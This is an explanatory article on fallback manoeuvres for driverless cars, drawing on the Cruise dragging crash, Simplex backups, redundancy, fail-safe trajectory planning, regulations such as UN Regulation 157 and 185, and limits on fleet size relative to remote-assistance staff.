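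The mistake began in perception, when the software recorded the woman's position inaccurately, partly because the car's own body hid her from the lidar. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, which was an acceptable place to stay, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software tried to move further over.

The crash only partly supports the idea that a fallback inherits the errors of the perception system it relies on. The software had also classified the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently, but Exponent found that this made no difference after the impact. Cruise's collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so it didn't have to identify her as a pedestrian. Designers can therefore reduce the errors a fallback inherits by making it depend on fewer details from the perception system.

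Cruise's rule was also a poor one. The car's own logic indicated that it had probably hit a person, yet it started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Even after a real side collision, someone could be under the wheels. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous.

A much simpler measurement, wheel speed, ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software mistook this for a vehicle malfunction and stopped the car four seconds after it had pulled away. The cameras and lidar had not triggered a stop. One camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. Without the stop triggered by the wheel sensors, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet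 (30 metres).

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars in November 2023. Cruise said that with the update, the car that hit a pedestrian that October would have stayed where it was after the collision. The recall report does not explain how the new software would respond to other kinds of collision.

### The available manoeuvres

A driving system that can't continue normally has several options, and each needs different parts of the car to work.

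| Option | What it needs | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at a lower speed | Perception, steering and brakes that still work well enough at that speed | The fault gets worse, or faster traffic hits the car from behind |
| Leave the road, for example for a depot | The same, for the whole journey there | The car drives for many minutes with a fault |
| Pull over | A clear view of the roadside, a correct map and working steering | The car hits someone on the way or blocks a cycle lane |
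| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and a path for the last few seconds | Rear-end collisions and blocked traffic |
| Ask for help | A connection, a free assistant and a safe place to wait | Late or wrong advice |

Cruise had five graded "degraded states" for malfunctions. In the mildest, the car finished its shift as usual. In the second, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned to a depot. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, a secondary driving system slowed the car gradually while steering it away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, after a total loss of the primary system, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

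The scheme assigned simpler manoeuvres to worse malfunctions, which is sensible because a car that has lost most of its abilities may not manage a complicated one. But its five states graded only the condition of the car's equipment. Exponent found no hardware or software failure that had contributed to the crash, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand. The car's picture of the street was wrong, and none of the five states covered that kind of error.

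### How one wrong estimate reverses the choice

Suppose a driverless car has bumped into something on a city street at night and stopped. It can stay in its lane or pull over to the kerb. The numbers in this comparison are invented, and 100 points of harm stand for one severe injury.

If the car stays, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that another vehicle hits it and severely injures someone, which counts as 0.5 points of harm. Blocking the lane until help arrives adds another 0.3 points. If the car pulls over, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a severe injury on the way, or 0.1 points. But if someone is trapped under the car, pulling over will almost certainly injure them severely.

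| | Stay in the lane | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is under the car | 0.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Someone is under the car | 0.8 points | About 100 points |

Pulling over is eight times better in the first row and more than a hundred times worse in the second. The break-even point is a 0.7 per cent probability that someone is under the car, so the car should pull over only if it is more than 99.3 per cent certain that nobody is there. Few perception systems could justify that much confidence just after the car has hit a person, when the sensors have their poorest view of the area underneath.

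The opposite mistake, in which a car wrongly detects a trapped person and stays put, does far less harm, causing 0.7 points of unnecessary harm. Because the two errors differ so much in the harm they cause, a designer who considers only which estimate is more likely will choose badly.

The car could also wait briefly and ask for help. If the 0.8 points of harm build up evenly over ten minutes, a ten-second wait adds about 0.013 points. The wait is worthwhile if it lets the assistant save a trapped person more than once in about 7,500 such stops. In the Cruise crash, remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. One later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and said that the bumps were audible. Ten seconds might well have been enough if the assistants had recognised the danger and the car had needed their permission to move. *Lessons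 from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also recommends waiting and asking for help.

If the chance of a severe injury from another vehicle is 5 per cent on a motorway, instead of 0.5 per cent, the expected harm of staying is 5.3 points and the break-even probability rises to 5.2 per cent. Pulling over then makes sense in many more cases, which is a good reason not to use one fixed rule for every road.

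### A simple controller behind a complex one

One way to limit inherited errors is to keep a second, much simpler controller ready, a design called a Simplex architecture. The complex controller, which may include neural networks, normally drives the car. The simple one can do little more than brake along a safe path, but engineers can test or even mathematically verify it much more thoroughly. A switch monitors the car and hands control to the simple controller when the complex one is about to take the car into danger.

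The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the backup brakes at 7 m/s² and takes 0.2 seconds to gain control. From 50 km/h, the car needs about 17 metres to stop, so the switch must act while the obstacle is at least that far away. If it acts at 12 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 29 km/h, even if the backup works perfectly.

The factory-fitted emergency brakes on the Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe were a backup of roughly this kind, but Uber had disabled them in automated mode. Cruise's secondary driving system is another example, but it would not have helped in San Francisco, because a backup has to be activated and the car had registered no malfunction when it began to pull over.

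A simple fallback also has limits in city traffic. A controller that only brakes needs very little information, but braking is sometimes the wrong response, for instance on a level crossing. A backup that steers around people must locate them, so it may need a perception system nearly as complex as the one it is supposed to replace.

### Two of everything

Redundancy means fitting a second sensor, computer, power supply or braking system that can take over from the first. It works very well against random hardware failures. Suppose a car has two computers that each fail once every 10,000 hours on average. When one fails, the other has to work for perhaps another minute while the car pulls over. If the failures are independent, the chance that the other computer also fails within that minute is about 1 in 600,000.

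If 1 per cent of failures affect both computers at once, the chance becomes 6,000 times as high, at about 1 in 100. A shared power supply or an overheated compartment could make both fail together, but shared software is the hardest cause to avoid. All 950 units in Cruise's recall had the same defect. A second computer with the same collision software would also have registered a side collision and chosen the same manoeuvre.

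For brakes and steering, a duplicate part is usually enough. For perception and decision-making, the backup should work differently from the main system, as the wheel sensors did. Engineers can also give the backup a sensor for places the main sensors cannot reach, such as the space under the car.

### A safe stop for every plan

A backup that begins planning when trouble arises may find that no safe stop is left. Fail-safe trajectory planning avoids this by working out the stop in advance. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) developed a version for city traffic at the Technical University of Munich, in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. Their method adds a safety layer to an existing planner, which may use machine learning. Several times a second, the car goes through these steps:

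1. The planner proposes a path and speed, called the intended trajectory.
2. The safety layer calculates every place that each road user could reach at each moment, given the limits of physics and the traffic rules.
3. It checks that the first short part of the intended trajectory avoids all those places.
4. It looks for a manoeuvre that starts where this part ends, brings the car to a safe state such as a standstill, and also avoids all those places.
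5. If both checks succeed, the car drives the first part of the new plan and stores the new safe stop.
6. If either fails, the car follows the safe stop it stored last time.

The condition in the third and fourth steps is that A(t), the area the car will occupy at time t, must not overlap O(t), the area other road users could occupy, at any time until the car is safe. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, used this condition in an earlier method and demonstrated it in test drives with a real car. The guarantee works by induction. If the car starts with a safe stop in reserve, each round either supplies a new one or leaves the old one available.

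In the earlier example of the woman at the zebra crossing, the car is 30 metres away and travelling at 40 km/h. The prediction component wrongly forecasts that she will wait, so the planner proposes to drive on at the same speed. The safety layer ignores the forecast because she could legally step out at any moment. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 15.4 metres to stop.

| Distance to the crossing now | Distance after another half-second at 40 km/h | Can the car still stop in time? | Result |
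|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0 m | 24.4 m | Yes | The car drives on |
| 24.4 m | 18.9 m | Yes | The car drives on |
| 18.9 m | 13.3 m | No | The car starts its stored stop |

If nothing changes, the car stops about 3.5 metres short of the crossing. If the planner produces a safe plan before then, perhaps because the woman has walked away, the car can follow it and carry on. An intervention can therefore be a moment of braking that nobody would count as a shutdown.

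Unlike runtime monitors, the method corrects a bad forecast without having to detect the error. It also doesn't require engineers to verify the neural network itself, a subject that the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes as little studied. A separate paper by Pek and Althoff finds the safe stops using convex optimisation, a type of calculation that computers can solve quickly and reliably. The survey also describes a version for lane changes, which lets a car recover if the manoeuvre becomes unsafe halfway through.

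Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. Inverse quotes their finding that the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. A TUM press release (2020) reported no loss of driving performance in simulations. These tests support the logic of the method, but recorded road users can't react to what the simulated car does. The claim that the method could drastically reduce accidents would need evidence from many miles on the road.

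The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- **Other people follow the traffic rules.** Pek and colleagues call their goal "legal safety", and *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*, a release from the publisher Springer Nature, states the same condition. The pedestrians in Tempe and San Francisco were both crossing where or when they shouldn't have been. Engineers can drop the assumption for someone who is visibly breaking a rule, but that would have been little use once the Nissan had thrown the woman into the next lane.
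- **The sensors have detected everyone.** Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, allow for uncertain measurements, but a measurement has to exist. If perception labels the woman at the crossing a signpost, the safety layer will approve a plan that hits her.
- **The car responds roughly as its model predicts.** Ice or worn brakes could make a verified stop too long.

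The second assumption matters most in the Cruise crash. The car had already reached a safe state by stopping, but a safety layer with the same inaccurate record of the woman's position would probably have approved the plan to pull over. Fail-safe planning therefore protects well against errors in prediction and planning, but poorly against errors in perception.

Caution in the second step also has a drawback. If engineers assume that any pedestrian on a pavement might run into the road, the car will crawl along every busy street. A car designed on the assumption that pedestrians cross only where the law allows will drive normally, but it won't always be able to stop safely for someone who crosses elsewhere.

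### What the law requires

Some regulations prescribe the fallback manoeuvre, and others require the manufacturer to prove that its own choice is safe enough.

| Rules | Status | Main requirement for the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | A controlled stop if the driver does not respond |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | In force since September 2022 | A manoeuvre that reaches a minimal risk condition |
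| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in May 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | Safe and legal driving, including when a user ignores a takeover request |
| California's revised rules | Adopted on 28 April 2026, with staggered starting dates | Quick answers to emergency crews and orders to leave emergency zones |
| UN Regulation 185, for automated driving systems | Adopted on 24 June 2026 | A safety case for the whole system |

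**Regulation 157** is the most specific of the five. It gives figures for how long the car must wait for the driver and how hard it may normally brake. The details may change, since a Council of the EU document lists the regulation among those due for amendment in June 2026.

An authority can easily test compliance with exact figures, but such figures suit products designed for a narrow range of conditions. The regulation covers roads without pedestrians, so its requirements could be based on the assumption that a gentle stop in the lane is usually acceptable.

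The newer UN Regulation 185 covers a much wider range of vehicles, from small quadricycles to buses and heavy lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs. No single fallback manoeuvre would suit all of them, so manufacturers must instead have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life and show that their test environments are credible. They must also monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News. Negotiators were still amending the fallback requirements in the final weeks before adoption.

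This approach can cover a fallback that no regulator has thought of, but it makes approval depend on how well the authority questions the manufacturer. Someone assessing Cruise's software, for example, would have had to ask what the car does after a side collision with a person, and why.

Governments normally have six months to object to a new regulation under the UN agreement that governs these approvals, so Regulation 185 should not take effect before early 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the same meetings established a global technical regulation on automated driving. It is meant for countries such as the United States that don't use the UN approval system, and they would have to write it into their own law.

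The EU's 2022 regulation originally applied only to vehicles built in small series. The UK's act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves much of the practical detail to secondary legislation. Cruise's car would have failed that safety standard, because Exponent found that an attentive driver would not have driven on.

California's new rules cover what companies must do after a car has stopped or strayed into an emergency. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give those crews access to a manual override, according to the California DMV. When local officials electronically declare an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

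The two-minute limit applies to the company's order. Cars inside the zone must then leave, but a stuck car can't. During the San Francisco power cut, the rule would therefore have kept more robotaxis away from the fires, but it would not have freed the car that delayed the ambulance.

The scope of the 30-second limit is less clear. The DMV describes it both as a limit for calls from emergency crews and as a property of the two-way communication link. If it covers only the link in the car, it would not help a dispatcher on hold with the company's hotline. The requirement for a voice link in the vehicle may also face a legal challenge. Covington warns that such design rules could conflict with federal powers over vehicle equipment.

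Police in California have been able to issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars since 1 July 2026, and the company must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area. This is probably its most useful power for regulating fallbacks, because the harm from a bad stop often depends on how many cars stop that way at once.

### Matching the response to the doubt

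The evidence supports a graded response that depends on the uncertainty in the car's perception of the street as well as on which parts have failed. A milder action can have a more sensitive trigger because a false alarm does less harm.

Suppose an undetected error would cause 100 points of harm on the invented scale used earlier. Stopping in the lane would prevent all of that harm but cause 0.8 points itself, so it reduces expected harm when the probability of an error exceeds 0.8 per cent. Slowing down would prevent only half of the harm but cause just 0.02 points, so it reduces expected harm when the probability exceeds 0.04 per cent. Slowing down is therefore justified at one-twentieth of the probability needed to justify a stop.

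This is the best answer to the objection that more fallback means more needless stops. A thousand false alarms would carry a penalty of 800 points if the car stopped each time, but only 20 if it slowed down. The objection is still partly right, because even mild braking can be dangerous. Cruise recalled its software again in August 2024, this time because cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) lists 1,194 affected units.

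Pressure to avoid needless stops can also make a fallback worse. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticised them for blocking traffic. He can't prove this motive, but the expected-harm comparison shows how it could lead to a bad rule. A designer who records blocked lanes every day but has never recorded a trapped pedestrian will tend to favour pulling over. According to Quinn Emanuel, the woman was the first pedestrian injured in a crash with a Cruise car in more than five million miles.

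Graded responses take engineering time because each additional response, and each change from one response to another, needs its own tests. For example, a car that has slowed down because its perception of a person was uncertain must not speed up again merely because it has lost track of that person.

### What independence costs

An independent backup adds weight, power use and parts that can fail. If a car has two computers that each fail once per 10,000 hours, it will have a computer failure every 5,000 hours. If it ends its trip whenever either fails, it will stop for computer faults twice as often as a car with one computer. The extra stops are mostly harmless, because the car still has a working computer and can choose a good place to stop. Companies and cities should accept this trade-off, but a count of shutdowns would make the safer car look worse.

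Independent perception takes more work, since the developer has to maintain two systems and decide what the car does when they disagree. A sensible compromise is to limit the second system to a few questions where a wrong answer could have severe consequences. Before moving off after a collision, the car could check for resistance at the wheels and for nearby objects that have disappeared from its object list, then ask a person to confirm that the way is clear. These checks would add little burden because collisions are rare.

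### Rehearsals

Cruise's staff were also unprepared for the crash. The remote assistants in Arizona could see and hear what had happened, but the company's incident team first classed the crash as minor. The team as a whole did not learn that the car had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning. A bystander called the emergency services, and nothing in the two reports suggests that Cruise did. The company had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive".

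A plan like that would probably fail its first realistic exercise, and the best reason to hold one is to find those failures. The exercise should cover the whole fleet, because the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan involved problems that no test of a single car would have revealed. A company could cut the connection to a group of cars on a closed site, send hundreds of simulated requests to its assistants, and have city dispatchers call the hotline at the same time.

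Such exercises take staff and vehicles away from paid work, and the city has to contribute too. A live test on public streets could cause the disruption it is meant to prevent, so companies will have to simulate most of the traffic. California requires companies to annually update their plans for working with emergency crews, and it has updated the related training requirements. These rules don't necessarily require a test with many stranded cars.

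### Limits on the number of cars

Emergency support needs far more capacity than it uses on an ordinary day. If each call to a hotline takes five minutes, two calls an hour keep one person busy for a sixth of the time. At four calls a minute, 20 people are busy at once, and the company needs more than 20 to answer new calls within 30 seconds. Those extra people would have little to do on the hotline for most of the year, though the company could train them for other work.

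The same reasoning gives a limit for remote assistance. Assistants can keep up as long as the number of cars in the affected area is no greater than:

assistants × (driving time between requests + time per answer) ÷ time per answer

If each answer takes one minute and cars drive for two minutes between requests, 70 assistants can support at most 210 cars. If the cars can drive for 20 minutes between requests, the limit rises to 1,470. With only two minutes between requests, a company would need about 267 assistants to run 800 cars. Making the cars less dependent on advice will usually be cheaper than hiring more assistants, but only if the cars can decide safely on their own.

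A regulator could use this calculation to set a limit based on the worst event a company has shown it can handle. This would mean fewer taxis on ordinary days, and perhaps more trips by human drivers, who crash more often than Waymo's cars do. A fixed ratio of cars to staff would be too crude, since it would penalise companies whose cars seldom need help. It would also have done little in Wuhan if the cars had lost their connection, because assistants can't help a car they can't reach. Each car therefore needs a fallback that works without a connection and gets it off a fast road when it can do so safely.
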